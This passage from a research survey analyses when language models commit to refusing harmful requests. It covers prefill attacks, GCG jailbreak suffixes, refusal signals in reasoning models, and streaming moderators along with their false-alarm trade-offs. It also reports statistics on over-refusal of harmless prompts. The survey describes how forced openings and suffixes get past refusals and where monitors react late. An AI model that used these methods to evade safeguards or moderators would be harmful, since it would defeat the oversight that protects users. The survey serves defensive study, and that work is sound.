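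When the reply began with a weaker opening, "I understand you're asking", the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered 29, which made it possible to compare the two groups. The harm score predicted refusal with an AUROC of 0.63 at layer 12 and 0.72 at the best layer, while prompt length and the number of alarming words predicted it no better than chance. The model's assessment of harm therefore still has some influence when the opening does not determine whether the model refuses, although 70 requests are too few for a precise estimate.

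### Where the harm signal has to return

Kwon then added the probe's harm direction to the hidden states during the reply, to see at which positions this would restore refusal. The test covered 22 positions in Qwen2.5-1.5B, made up of the four tokens of the forced opening and the next 18 tokens the model wrote. Kwon made all the changes at layer 12, and each row uses 100 harmful requests.

| Where Kwon added the harm direction | Refusals |
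|---|---|
| Nowhere | 3% |
| All 22 positions | 41% |
| First half | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| Onset of the reply only | 9% |
| All positions, at half strength | 0% |
| Every second position | 1% |
| Every second position, at double strength | 48% |

Adding the signal to the first half of the window restored as many refusals as adding it to the whole window, while adding it to the second half restored almost none. The total amount of added signal can't explain this difference, because the second half at double strength received about as much as the whole window at normal strength. The signal also has to be strong enough at each position, since halving it everywhere removed the effect.

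The first half includes the forced words, and the direction must be added both there and at several tokens afterwards for the model to refuse often. In a follow-up with 60 requests, adding the direction only at tokens the model wrote itself produced at most 3% refusals. Adding it at the forced words and the first token after them produced 10%, and adding it throughout the first half produced 57%.

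A longer opening was harder to reverse. The harm direction brought back refusal in 86% of cases after "Sure," alone, but in only 6% to 12% after "Sure, here is a detailed step-by-step guide:".

Some of the effect comes from simply disturbing the model, but the harm direction also has a partial effect of its own. In a separate test at the same layer, the harm direction restored 48% of refusals, while random directions of the same size averaged 14%. When Kwon trained the direction on one set of requests and tested it on another, the figures were 42% and 13%.

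A richer signal worked better. Kwon took the average state early in the model's normal replies, which were refusals, and subtracted the average state early in its replies after the forced opening. Adding this difference over the first half restored 74% of refusals on 100 new requests, while a random vector of the same size restored 0%. In Phi-3-mini, adding the difference restored 69%.

The difference seems to do more than make the model write refusal words, even though it was computed from replies that were already refusing. On harmless requests with the same forced opening, it raised refusals only from 12% to 18%. If it only produced refusal wording, that increase should have been much larger.

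### Ordinary continuation or a disabled safety gate?

A forced opening may suppress a mechanism built by safety training, or the model may just be continuing the text. To separate these explanations, Kwon prevented the first nine tokens of the model's own text from attending to the forced words. A control removed the same amount of attention from other parts of the prompt. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, cutting attention to the forced words raised refusals from 3% to 24%, compared with 1% under the control. The same cut later in the reply had almost no effect.

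Kwon repeated the experiment on base models, which have no safety training to suppress. They rarely refuse, so Kwon compared the share of replies with harmful content.

| Model | No cut | Attention to forced words cut | Same amount cut elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, chat | 51% | 18% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base | 64% | 25% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, chat | 16% | 0% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 68% | 30% | 66% |

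The base models also continued in line with the forced opening words, so safety training isn't needed to explain why models do this. This fits the earlier finding that a base model forced to begin with an apology usually goes on to refuse.

Safety training does seem to affect what happens when the pull of the opening weakens. Kwon measured how much of the probability lost by the compliant continuation went to refusal words:

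$$c=\frac{\Delta p_{\text{refuse}}}{-\Delta p_{\text{comply}}}$$

For each percentage point that compliance lost, refusal gained about 0.24 points in the 1.5-billion-parameter chat model and 0.03 in its base version. This could reflect a suppressed safety mechanism coming back or just a learned habit of refusing when no other continuation is strong, and the measurement can't distinguish the two.

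The cut also has limits as a test. The model predicts its first free token from the state at the last forced word, so blocking attention from later tokens can't change that prediction. In the 7B chat model, the cut removed harmful content but didn't restore refusals. The refusal rate was 20% with the cut and 24% without it.

Kwon reports several results that looked stronger until a control undermined them:

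- Replacing the whole hidden state at the start of the reply with an average harmful one restored refusal in 100% of cases. An average harmless state did the same, so the replacement was merely disrupting the forced continuation.
- The state at the start of the reply moved sharply away from the harm direction after "Sure, here is". It moved even further after "Here's a fun fact:", so the measurement mainly reflected the words at that position.
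- Adding the harm direction at every position, including the prompt, restored up to 83% of refusals but also made the model refuse 40% of harmless requests.
- An early version of the position experiment included the forced words in one condition but not in the others. The results above come from the corrected version.
- Kwon first concluded that refusal relied on a feature separate from harm, then withdrew this because unnecessary refusals of alarming but harmless prompts had distorted the comparison.

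The full set of experiments covers only Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-mini, so the exact length of the early window may not carry over to larger models.

### Starting the assistant's turn again

If the model complies because it is continuing its own text, interrupting that text might restore refusal. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested this by inserting the assistant header, the template tokens that normally open the assistant's turn, into the middle of a harmful reply.

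The procedure works as follows:

1. At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, make a temporary copy of the reply so far.
2. Add the assistant header to the copy and let the model write up to 20 more tokens.
3. If these contain a refusal, stop the original reply and show the refusal instead.
4. Otherwise, discard the copy and let the original reply continue.

For the tests, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT model to write harmful answers averaging more than 3,500 tokens, then used the beginnings of these answers as forced openings. The table shows results for Gemma-2-9B after 500 forced tokens. Each range covers the results from four collections of harmful requests.

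| Method | Refusals after 500 forced tokens |
|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0% to 1% |
| Recovery training, as proposed by Qi and colleagues | 47% to 61% |
| Reinserted assistant header | 79% to 94% |
| Asking the model whether its reply was harmful | 95% to 99% |
| Probe on the reinserted header | 99.7% to 100% |

Recovery training helped much less here than in the original tests, which used at most 40 forced tokens. It may teach a model to recover only within roughly the lengths used in training. Its effect was also easy to undo, as 50 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary instructions cut refusals at a depth of 100 tokens from 90% to 10%.

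Claude Sonnet 4 refused fewer than 25% of requests after 100 forced tokens. With the header reinserted, it refused more than 95% after 500 forced tokens. The method required no extra training, so the model must already have had the ability to refuse.

The hidden states may explain why the header helps. Zhang and colleagues compared harmful and harmless conversations at different depths. As the reply grew longer, harm became easier to detect from the state at the reinserted word "assistant" but harder to detect at the reply's last ordinary token. In most of the models they tested, a linear probe on the header classified more than 99.5% of examples correctly. The probe also worked on datasets it had not been trained on.

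The states at a reinserted header can draw on more evidence than the model had for its original decision, because the header follows part of a harmful answer as well as the request. The header also marks the start of a turn, where safety training has taught the model to refuse. The result shows that a model can reach a new decision partway through a reply, but not that it would have done so without the reinserted header.

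Partway through a reply, models can still fail to refuse even when a probe detects harm at the new header. Some models, including a DeepSeek model, refused less reliably after the interruption, although the probe still detected nearly all the harmful replies.

### When the model reads the request too late

Sometimes a model can't settle on refusal before the reply begins because it hasn't yet worked out what the request is about. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The request hid a dangerous word in the first letters of other words and asked the model to put those letters together and answer.

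The model combined the letters as it wrote its reply, without first forming an internal representation of the dangerous subject. It could use the word when processing later tokens only after it had written it. Even then, it began to answer and refused only at the start of the next sentence. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the delay partly to the pressure to keep a sentence grammatical, and starting a new sentence gave the model a natural chance to change course.

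Here the word that makes the request recognisably harmful appears in the model's reply. A probe over the prompt could miss the harm, even if the probe worked perfectly on requests that the model understood. So when a reply starts by complying, the model may not have recognised the request as harmful.

Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation with a replacement model, which approximates the original using 30 million features that are easier to interpret. They then changed features in the original model to check the explanation. The method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from these successes. The case shows that a production model can recognize a harmful request late, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

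### Agents that refuse after they have begun

A late refusal matters more when the model is an agent, a system that carries out tasks with tools such as search engines or social media accounts, because it may already have acted before it refuses. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) examined this with simulated tools and harmful tasks from the AgentHarm benchmark. They added up to 200,000 tokens of other text to the prompt and called a refusal delayed if the agent had made at least one tool call first.

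Few refusals were delayed, but their share grew with longer prompts, especially for Grok 4 Fast. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that the early steps of a task may look harmless. For example, an agent might search for information about a person and refuse only when the next step is to post something harmful about them. This doesn't necessarily mean the agent reversed an earlier decision about the task, since it may be judging each action separately. Agents also usually start a new assistant turn after each tool result, so they have a new set of template tokens at which to refuse.

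Adding 200,000 tokens of text to the prompt raised GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks from about 5% to about 40%, while Grok 4 Fast started at about 80% and refused far less often as the prompt grew. At that length, Grok's success rate on harmless tasks also fell to zero, and GPT-4.1-nano's fell by half. Hadeliya and colleagues therefore doubt that all the refusals came from safety training. Some agents may have stopped because they could no longer follow the task.

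### Who can still force an opening?

Anyone who runs an open model can choose the first words of its reply. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested more than 20 kinds of forced opening in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* and found that these openings worked consistently against all the major open models of the time. Some large reasoning models resisted generic openings but not ones written for each model.

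The developer of a closed model decides whether users can force the opening of a reply. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once recommended forced openings to control a reply's format or keep Claude in character, but Anthropic has since removed the feature from newer models. According to *Bedrock (Claude 4.6) 環境における pre-fill 廃止と代替手段の整理* (2026), a Japanese developer's guide to the change, code that supplied the start of the reply worked with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but returned an error with Sonnet 4.6.

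Removing the feature doesn't stop attacks that get the model to write the opening itself. GCG, for example, searches for a string that, when added to the request, makes a reply such as "Sure, here is" more likely. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) found that the string acts mainly on the template tokens before the reply. In Gemma-2-2B, the string contributed about 1.5 times as much to the attention output at the last template token as other kinds of added text did, and the harmful request contributed very little.

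When Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked attention from the template tokens to the added string, nearly all the previously successful attacks failed. They then repeated the test with a forced affirmative opening, so the string no longer had to produce one. Blocking the same attention still stopped most of the attacks for most strings. The template states must therefore keep influencing the reply after its first words, which we would not expect if refusal depended only on those words.

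Ben-Tov and colleagues copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from successful attacks into failed ones, which made most of the failed attacks succeed. Copying the outputs at the reply tokens as well made slightly more succeed, and nearly all of that gain came from the first few tokens of the reply.

### Does the model notice that the words aren't its own?

A model might abandon a forced opening because of harm, or because the opening doesn't sound like something it would have written. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this with harmless questions about preferences, such as a choice between independent and blockbuster games. They kept only questions that a model answered consistently and inserted text that argued for the other option. They then recorded whether the model returned to its usual preference and whether, when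 asked afterwards, it recognised that the text wasn't its own.

Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never mistook its own text for an insertion. It often returned to its usual answer without recognising the insertion, or recognised the insertion and still continued from it. Differences in style mainly affected whether it recognised the insertion, while disagreement with the model's own preference mainly affected whether it returned to its usual answer.

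These questions weren't about harm, so the percentages don't apply to refusals. But the results make experiments with forced openings harder to interpret. If a capable model refuses after a harmful opening, it may be responding to the harm, to a mismatch with its usual behaviour, or to signs that someone else wrote the text. Using an opening sampled from the model itself would reduce the mismatch and the signs of outside authorship, but strongly safety-trained models seldom produce harmful openings.

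### Models that don't write from left to right

The idea of a first reply token makes less sense for diffusion language models. These start with a reply made up entirely of blanks and fill it in over many rounds, called denoising steps. At each step the model predicts a word for every blank but keeps only some of these predictions. The model can settle a word near the end before the first word, and that later word can influence the ones before it because every prediction can draw on the whole reply.

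Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, used this to separate early positions from early denoising steps. Before denoising began, they placed the words "Sure, here are the following steps:" at different points in a 128-token reply to a harmful request. The table shows the share of harmful replies.

| Start of the forced text | LLaDA-8B-Instruct | Dream-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
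| No forced text | 1% | 2% |
| Beginning of the reply | 94% | 74% |
| 12.5% of the way through | 72% | 32% |
| 25% | 51% | 20% |
| 50% | 38% | 5% |
| 75% | 30% | 5% |

In LLaDA, forced text had a large effect even near the end of the reply, so words fixed at an early step can matter wherever they are. Dream was much less sensitive to forced text in the second half of the reply, so how much position matters depends on the model.

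In another experiment, Wang, Shi and colleagues waited until a chosen step and then fixed "sorry" or "can't" in place if either word was the model's top prediction for any blank. Doing this in the first few steps reduced harmful replies from the base models, but doing it after about step 8 made little difference.

Signs of refusal appeared in 98% of LLaDA's unsafe replies, but the model finalized a refusal word in only 4% of them. It did so in 98% of safe replies, where the signs lasted about three times as long. For diffusion language models like LLaDA, commitment depends on whether a tentative refusal lasts until the model finalizes the words. A decoding method that finalized persistent refusal words early reduced harmful replies.

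## Do reasoning models decide before they reason?

For many requests, the hidden state at the start of a model's written reasoning already predicts whether the model will refuse. For others, refusal depends on what the model happens to write while it reasons. In some models with weak safety training, a refusal signal stays strong through the reasoning, then drops sharply just before the answer. Most of the evidence comes from open models of 7 to 20 billion parameters.

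### What written reasoning adds

A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1 or DeepSeek-R1, writes out its reasoning before its answer, with fixed marker tokens between the two. So the first token after the chat template is usually something like "Okay", not "Sorry" or "Sure", and hundreds or thousands of tokens may follow before the answer begins. Each token has its own hidden states, which can depend on the request and all the earlier reasoning.

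On one view, the model decides at the extra token positions that reasoning adds. It can work out what a request is for, compare it with safety rules and change course before the user sees an answer. On the other view, the model has effectively chosen by the end of the prompt, and the reasoning justifies that choice.

Some evidence for the second view comes from outside safety. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how reasoning models choose whether to call a tool. A linear probe could read this choice before the reasoning, in some cases before its first token. Steering the hidden states towards the opposite choice changed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The models then often justified the new choice in their reasoning instead of resisting it.

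### Predicting refusal from the first reasoning token

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) ran a similar test for refusal on Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning (14 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-20B. Each model replied to 2,500 harmful prompts, most of them jailbreaks, and 6,750 harmless prompts of a kind models often refuse. A final answer counted as a refusal if at least three of four safety classifiers labeled it as one.

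A linear probe trained on the last-layer hidden state of the first reasoning token predicted refusal with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95 and a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the probe's accuracy on refusals and its accuracy on compliant answers, so guessing gives 50%. A classifier that saw only the first word of the reasoning had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.60, so most of the information is in the hidden state rather than the word.

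Probes at 20 positions in the prompt predicted the outcome poorly until near the end, where their accuracy rose sharply. Ri and colleagues left out the template's fixed tokens, so their result doesn't show whether refusal forms at those tokens, as it seems to in ordinary chat models.

The first-word baseline does not rule out another shortcut. The prompts come from seven collections, and a probe could do fairly well just by recognising which one a prompt resembles, because the models refuse prompts from some collections far more often than from others. For example, GPT-OSS-20B refused 58% of the harmless prompts from OR-Bench but only 3% of those from CoCoNot. A classifier trained on the full text of the requests would help to measure this effect, as would the disagreement statistic of Mishra and colleagues, which compares models on requests that only one of them refuses.

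### How much does the rest of the reasoning change?

To see when the outcome settles, Ri and colleagues sampled eight reasonings per prompt and cut each one after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of its length. They then sampled eight final answers from each cut. If a share $q$ of the eight answers are refusals, the disagreement among them is

$$4q(1-q),$$

which is 0 if all eight agree and 1 if they split evenly. A single dissenting answer gives 0.44. With only the first 20% of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2 in every model, and it fell further with longer cuts.

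Ri and colleagues conclude that the outcome rarely changes after the first fifth of the reasoning, but this measure only compares answers from the same cut. It shows that the model has a fairly firm answer at 20%, not that it would give the same answer at 100%. If all eight answers complied at 20% and all eight refused at 100%, the disagreement would be zero at both points. Some answers must have changed as the reasoning continued, because longer reasoning led to more compliance with both harmful and harmless prompts in most of the models.

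Ri and colleagues tested this more directly by sampling 32 replies per prompt with reasoning and 32 without. The majority outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Where it changed, the models didn't become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Reasoning made three models comply more often with both kinds of request, and made GPT-OSS-20B refuse both more often.

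*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that switching on reasoning changed non-compliance by at most 1.5 percentage points in Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3. This suggests that reasoning has no large, general effect on how often these models refuse, although changes in opposite directions on individual prompts could cancel out in the overall rate.

Reasoning can also appear to change direction without much effect on the answer. Ri and colleagues had three language models label each sentence of the reasoning as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of reasoning traces switched between refusal and compliance at least once. To test whether a switch affected the answer, they sampled 100 answers from just before it and 100 from just after. In 71% to 92% of cases, the refusal rate didn't change significantly. About three quarters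 of the switches came when at least 95% of the answers already agreed. The switches that did have a significant effect nearly always moved the refusal rate in the direction the text suggested.

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) found that reasoning models seldom explore harmful ideas in their reasoning. When they do, the answer tends to become more harmful.

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, found that the reasoning plays a larger role. They trained a probe to predict from a model's hidden states whether its answer to a harmful request would be safe. The probe's F1 score rose steadily from about 50 with none of the reasoning to between 75 and 80 with all of it, and its predictions became reliable after about half. The early scores may understate how much the hidden states reveal about the answer at that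 point, because the probe was trained on states from the end of the reasoning. The models also differ from those Ri and colleagues studied, as they had been fine-tuned on reasoning examples, mainly from maths and science, without further safety training.

In a test on 60 examples, the probe predicted the safety of the answers from the hidden states better than GPT-4.1 or human readers did from the written reasoning. In one case, the model wrote in its reasoning that a task was illegal and that it shouldn't respond, but then gave the harmful instructions.

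### Interventions that add safety reasoning

If models used their reasoning well, prompting them to consider safety should help them refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Ri and colleagues tested three methods that insert text while the model reasons. One starts the reasoning with a sentence about safety. Another prompts the model every 32 tokens to check whether its text is harmful, and rewrites the most recent part if the answer is yes. The third inserts a reminder when the model's predictions suddenly become more certain.

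Each cell gives the share of harmful prompts answered, then the share of harmless prompts refused. The rates are high because Ri and colleagues chose difficult prompts.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Olmo-3-7B-Think | Phi-4-Reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% / 6% | 71% / 21% | 47% / 39% | 27% / 45% |
| Safety sentence at the start | 68% / 14% | 31% / 49% | 32% / 72% | 23% / 49% |
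| Check every 32 tokens | 87% / 6% | 38% / 44% | 33% / 71% | 30% / 43% |
| Reminders | 81% / 11% | 33% / 45% | 33% / 70% | 21% / 49% |

The inserted text mostly made the models refuse more requests of all kinds. It also reduced the number of times the models changed position while reasoning, by more than 60% in Olmo.

Six training methods had larger effects but the same problem. ThinkSafe, which fine-tunes a model on safe reasoning that the model itself wrote, cut the share of harmful prompts that Qwen3-8B answered from 87% to 31%, but raised its refusals of harmless prompts from 6% to 45%. STAR-1, which uses safety reasoning from another source, cut GPT-OSS-20B's refusals of harmless prompts from 45% to 15%, but raised its harmful answers from 27% to 72%. None of the nine methods reduced both kinds of error in any of the four models.

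### Cutting the reasoning after each sentence

Other experiments suggest that the reasoning has more influence on the decision. Researchers tested Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and two smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they were trained to imitate its reasoning. They sampled up to five reasoning traces per prompt and five answers per trace, then scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full harmful help. The table shows the average standard deviation of the scores.

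| Model | Same prompt | Same prompt and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Holding the reasoning fixed roughly halved the spread among replies to the same prompt in the distilled models and almost removed it in GPT-OSS-20B. Much of the difference between replies therefore arises while the model writes its reasoning. For one prompt, every answer generated from two of the five reasoning traces gave full harmful help, and every answer from the other three was a refusal.

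To locate the sentence that settles the outcome, the researchers resampled:

1. Choose a prompt for which some reasonings lead to refusal and others to a harmful answer.
2. Cut one of these reasonings after its first sentence.
3. Let the model continue from there ten times, and score the answers.
4. Repeat the cut after each later sentence, and look for the point at which the scores stop changing.

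The first sentence could settle the outcome in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, while the outcome developed more gradually in GPT-OSS-20B. Ten samples give only a rough estimate of a refusal rate, with a standard error of up to 0.16.

Small differences in the first sentence had large effects. For a request to create a hoax website, two openings that described what the user was asking for led to refusal in all 15 replies. Two others, in which the model took up the task as its own, led to average harm scores of 0.60 and 0.77. These openings came from the Llama-based model, but they had much the same effect on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from the same teacher. Some first-person openings on other prompts led to refusal, so first-person wording alone doesn't determine the outcome.

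The researchers chose these prompts because their outcomes varied. The results show at what point the model decides in cases where its reasoning affects the outcome, but not how common those cases are.

### How an early prediction can leave room for a late decision

An accurate probe at the first reasoning token may seem to rule out many decisions during the reasoning. It doesn't, as an invented example with 1,000 prompts shows:

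| Type of prompt | Prompts | Refusals if each runs once |
|---|---|---|
| The model always refuses | 300 | 300 |
| The model always complies | 300 | 0 |
| The reasoning decides, with even odds | 400 | 200 |

Suppose a probe gives these three groups scores of 1, 0 and 0.5. It identifies the undecided prompts but can't predict their outcomes. The 500 refusals and 500 compliant answers can be paired in 250,000 ways. The probe ranks every pair correctly except the 200 × 200 = 40,000 in which both prompts were undecided. Those are ties, which each count as half a correct ranking, so the AUROC is 230,000 / 250,000 = 0.92.

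If the probe treats the undecided prompts as refusals, it classifies all 500 refusals correctly but only 300 of the 500 compliant answers, for a balanced accuracy of 80%. Both figures fall within the ranges that Ri and colleagues report, even though the reasoning determines 40% of the outcomes here. A researcher who resampled only the 400 undecided prompts would find that the model decided during the reasoning every time.

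The standard deviations above give a rough idea of how large the undecided group is. If every prompt were either fully settled or evenly split between scores of 0 and 1, an average standard deviation of 0.045 would mean that 9% of prompts were undecided in GPT-OSS-20B. The same calculation gives 21% for Qwen3-8B and 42% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Real prompts can also have uneven odds or partly harmful answers, so these percentages are useful only for comparing the models.

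### The refusal cliff

A model's tendency to refuse can also change at the end of its reasoning. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) tracked a refusal score from the first prompt token to the last reasoning token. They computed the score with a linear probe trained on the last-layer state at the final token of 256 examples, a mix of refusals and ordinary answers.

In poorly aligned models, including the 7B and 8B models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the score rose and levelled off about as high as in well-aligned models. It then dropped sharply in the last few tokens, where fixed markers close the reasoning, which Yin and colleagues call the refusal cliff. Models from the Phi and Qwen3 families had little or no cliff, and their scores sometimes rose at the end.

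The high scores before the drop may not show that the model was set to refuse. In the probe's training data, every refusal was a reply to a harmful request and every other answer was a reply to an ordinary one. The probe may therefore partly detect harm, which a model can recognise without being set to refuse.

*What the model knows but does not say* (2026) found such a separation in a medical model. Signs of concern about safety appeared while the model read 11 of the 14 requests it refused and none of 20 harmless ones. A refusal stance emerged mainly once it began to reply. When the model gave in to a request, the same signs of concern appeared, but no refusal stance formed.

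Yin and colleagues traced the cliff to a small number of attention heads whose output at the closing markers lowered the refusal score. The two distilled models gave harmful replies to about 32% of plain harmful requests, and switching off 3% of the heads brought that rate below 10%. They had used the probe to choose these heads, so switching them off was bound to raise the refusal score, but the drop in harmful replies shows that the heads also affect behaviour.

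Ending the reasoning early made the cliff smaller and refusals more common. The size of the cliff also helps in choosing training data. After fine-tuning on the 700 examples with the largest cliffs, the distilled models gave harmful replies to 3% to 5% of plain harmful requests, compared with 1% to 2.5% after training on the full set of about 40,000.

### The drop at the first reasoning token

*First Token Matters* reports a drop in the refusal signal at the start of the reasoning. It compares three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with ordinary chat models from the same families. It measures the signal at a token by projecting each layer's hidden state onto a refusal vector taken from the chat model, then averaging the results over all layers. Both kinds of model had fairly similar signals while reading harmful prompts. At the first generated token, the signal stayed strong in the chat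 models but fell in the reasoning models.

The paper measures how much the gap between the two models in each pair widened at that token, as a percentage of the average signal strength around it. Over 100 harmful prompts, this figure was 189% for the Llama-based 8B pair, 100% for the Qwen-based 14B pair and 20% for the Qwen-based 7B pair.

The logit lens suggests that part of this drop comes from the format of the reply. In the last layer, "Okay" had a probability of 0.55 and "Alright" 0.45, which left almost nothing for the "I" that opens many refusals. This happens even when the model later refuses, so these words mark the start of reasoning rather than a decision to comply. In the 8B model, the refusal signal also dropped for harmless prompts.

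The start of the reasoning still affects the outcome. The table shows the share of harmful requests that led to harmful replies after each intervention at the first token.

| Start of the reasoning | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 49.2% | 37.4% |
| The single token "Safety" | 20.1% | 4.5% |
| Four-token safety phrase | 27.8% | 8.3% |
| Eight-token safety sentence | 24.6% | 10.5% |
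| Refusal direction added at the first token | 15.0% | 7.4% |

One token worked about as well as eight, so the effect doesn't depend on the model writing out a safety argument first. A neutral word would have been a useful control, because any opening that replaces "Okay" might change the reasoning. The eight-token sentence also raised the error rate on XSTest from 5.2% to 22.4% in the 8B model and from 13.2% to 38.0% in the 7B model. Ri and colleagues used the same sentence as their safety opening, and it had a similar drawback there.

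Where the vector was inserted mattered more than length. In the 8B model, a trained vector inserted just before the reasoning cut harmful replies to 2.2%. A vector trained the same way for the start of the user's prompt gave a rate of 41.9%, no better than using no vector.

### How far do the results fit together?

The refusal signal at the first reasoning token can be weak and still accurately predict whether the model will refuse. Suppose the signal averages 9 in a chat model, but at this token in a reasoning model it is 3 for requests the model will refuse and 1 for those it will answer. The signal is much weaker in the reasoning model, yet any threshold between 1 and 3 predicts the outcome perfectly.

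The middle of the reasoning looks like a contradiction. Yin and colleagues found high refusal scores there, while Ri and colleagues found that eventual refusals and eventual compliance were hardest to tell apart. Their measure divides the squared distance between the average hidden states of the two groups by the variation within the groups:

$$J(t)=\frac{\lVert\mu_R(t)-\mu_C(t)\rVert^2}{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_W(t)}.$$

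The scores separated the harmful requests that the model refused from those it answered well at the first reasoning token, less well through the middle, and better again towards the end. If a model recognises harm in nearly all harmful requests, its scores will be high in the middle whether or not it goes on to refuse, so they won't separate the two groups there. They would separate them again at the end if the cliff, a sharp drop in the score near the end of reasoning, occurs mainly for requests that the model goes on to answer.

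It is harder to explain how the outcome could settle in the first fifth of the reasoning and still change at the last few tokens. The choice of models may explain part of the difference, since two of the four that Ri and colleagues tested come from families with little or no cliff. The cliff could also be predictable. If a model nearly always loses its refusal signal on a certain kind of request, a probe at the first token can learn to predict compliance before the drop occurs. But in that case, ending the reasoning early would increase refusals only if the later tokens also mattered. Running both tests on the same prompts and models would show whether the cliff reverses an earlier decision or completes it.

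The decision to refuse may also be spread across a model's hidden states and its written reasoning. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) steered the hidden states of R1-Distill-Llama-8B away from refusal. Steering had the least effect when the original reasoning stayed in place, more when they removed the reasoning, and the most when the model rewrote it under steering. The rewritten reasoning kept part of its effect even without steering. In this model, both the hidden states and the text carry the decision, so changing only one often leaves the refusal intact.

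Much of the evidence for late or fragile decisions comes from models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which may have learned the form of their teacher's reasoning without learning to use it in the same way. In one comparison, GPT-OSS-20B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, had outcomes that varied less and formed more gradually than those of distilled models. It is also more than twice the size of those models, so the difference may not come from the training method.

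## How soon can a streaming moderator stop a harmful reply?

Open moderators can stop about nine in ten harmful replies by the end of the first harmful sentence. They could stop more, and sooner, but they would also cut off more harmless replies, because a moderator that checks every token has hundreds of chances to be wrong in a single reply.

A provider that checks only finished replies must either keep the user waiting or show text it may later have to withdraw. Streaming moderation avoids this choice by scoring the reply while the model writes it. The moderator can be a separate language model that reads the text, or a small classifier that reads the hidden states of the model writing the reply.

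### How false alarms add up

Suppose a moderator has a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each token of a harmless reply, independently of the other tokens. The chance of at least one false alarm in 500 tokens is

$$1-0.999^{500}\approx 0.39,$$

so the moderator would cut off 39% of harmless replies of that length. To cut off only 0.1% of them, it would need a false-alarm rate of about two per million tokens. Stopping at the first alarm amounts to using the highest score over all tokens, the rule that flagged every harmless XSTest prompt when Doda applied it to requests.

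Waiting for a second alarm helps, but how much it helps depends on where that alarm has to occur. The table shows the share of harmless replies the same moderator would cut off under three rules.

| Rule for stopping | 500-token replies | 5,000-token replies |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 39% | 99% |
| Two alarms anywhere in the reply | 9% | 96% |
| Two alarms in a row | 0.05% | 0.5% |

A word that causes a false alarm at one token often raises the score at the next token too, so waiting for two high scores in a row prevents fewer false alarms than you would expect from the table.

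Averaging scores over windows of tokens, as He and colleagues did, also reduces false alarms. If one token in a window of 16 scores 1 and the rest score 0, the average is only 0.0625.

Both remedies delay detection. If the scores jump from 0 to 1 when a reply turns harmful, a 16-token average takes eight tokens to reach 0.5. The segment-level probe of He and colleagues, which needs high scores in several windows, should take longer still.

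### Labelling the harmless start of a harmful reply

A harmful reply often begins with words such as "Here is how to", which could also introduce a recipe. Labeling every token of a harmful reply as harmful in the training data may teach the moderator to flag ordinary openings, but labeling only the clearly harmful words may make it react late.

Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, treat a reply as safe until its text becomes unsafe. Their moderator, Qwen3Guard-Stream, is a language model with two heads, or small classifiers, attached to its last layer. One head judges the request at the token that closes the user's turn. The other judges the reply after every token. To get token labels for the reply head, they used this procedure:

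1. Cut a harmful reply after a given token and have several language models continue it.
2. Use a moderator that reads whole replies to check whether at least 85% of the completed versions are unsafe or controversial.
3. If so, ask another language model whether the text up to the cut is already unsafe, without predicting what comes next.
4. Find the first token that passes both tests, and give that token and all later ones the harmful label.

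Language models may continue a harmless opening in a harmful way. Without the third step, the procedure would count such an opening as harmful because of text the other models added.

In use, Qwen3Guard-Stream flags a reply only after it classifies two tokens in a row as harmful. Judging unfinished text made its 8-billion-parameter version slightly less accurate, with an average F1 of 81.1 on seven sets of English replies, compared with 83.9 for the version that reads whole replies.

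*From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Streaming Content Monitor, which uses token labels that take less work to produce. A language model labelled each sentence of a harmful reply. In the harmful sentences, a program then marked content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, as harmful and left words such as "of" unmarked. These labels are rough, since an ordinary noun counts as harmful if it appears in a harmful sentence.

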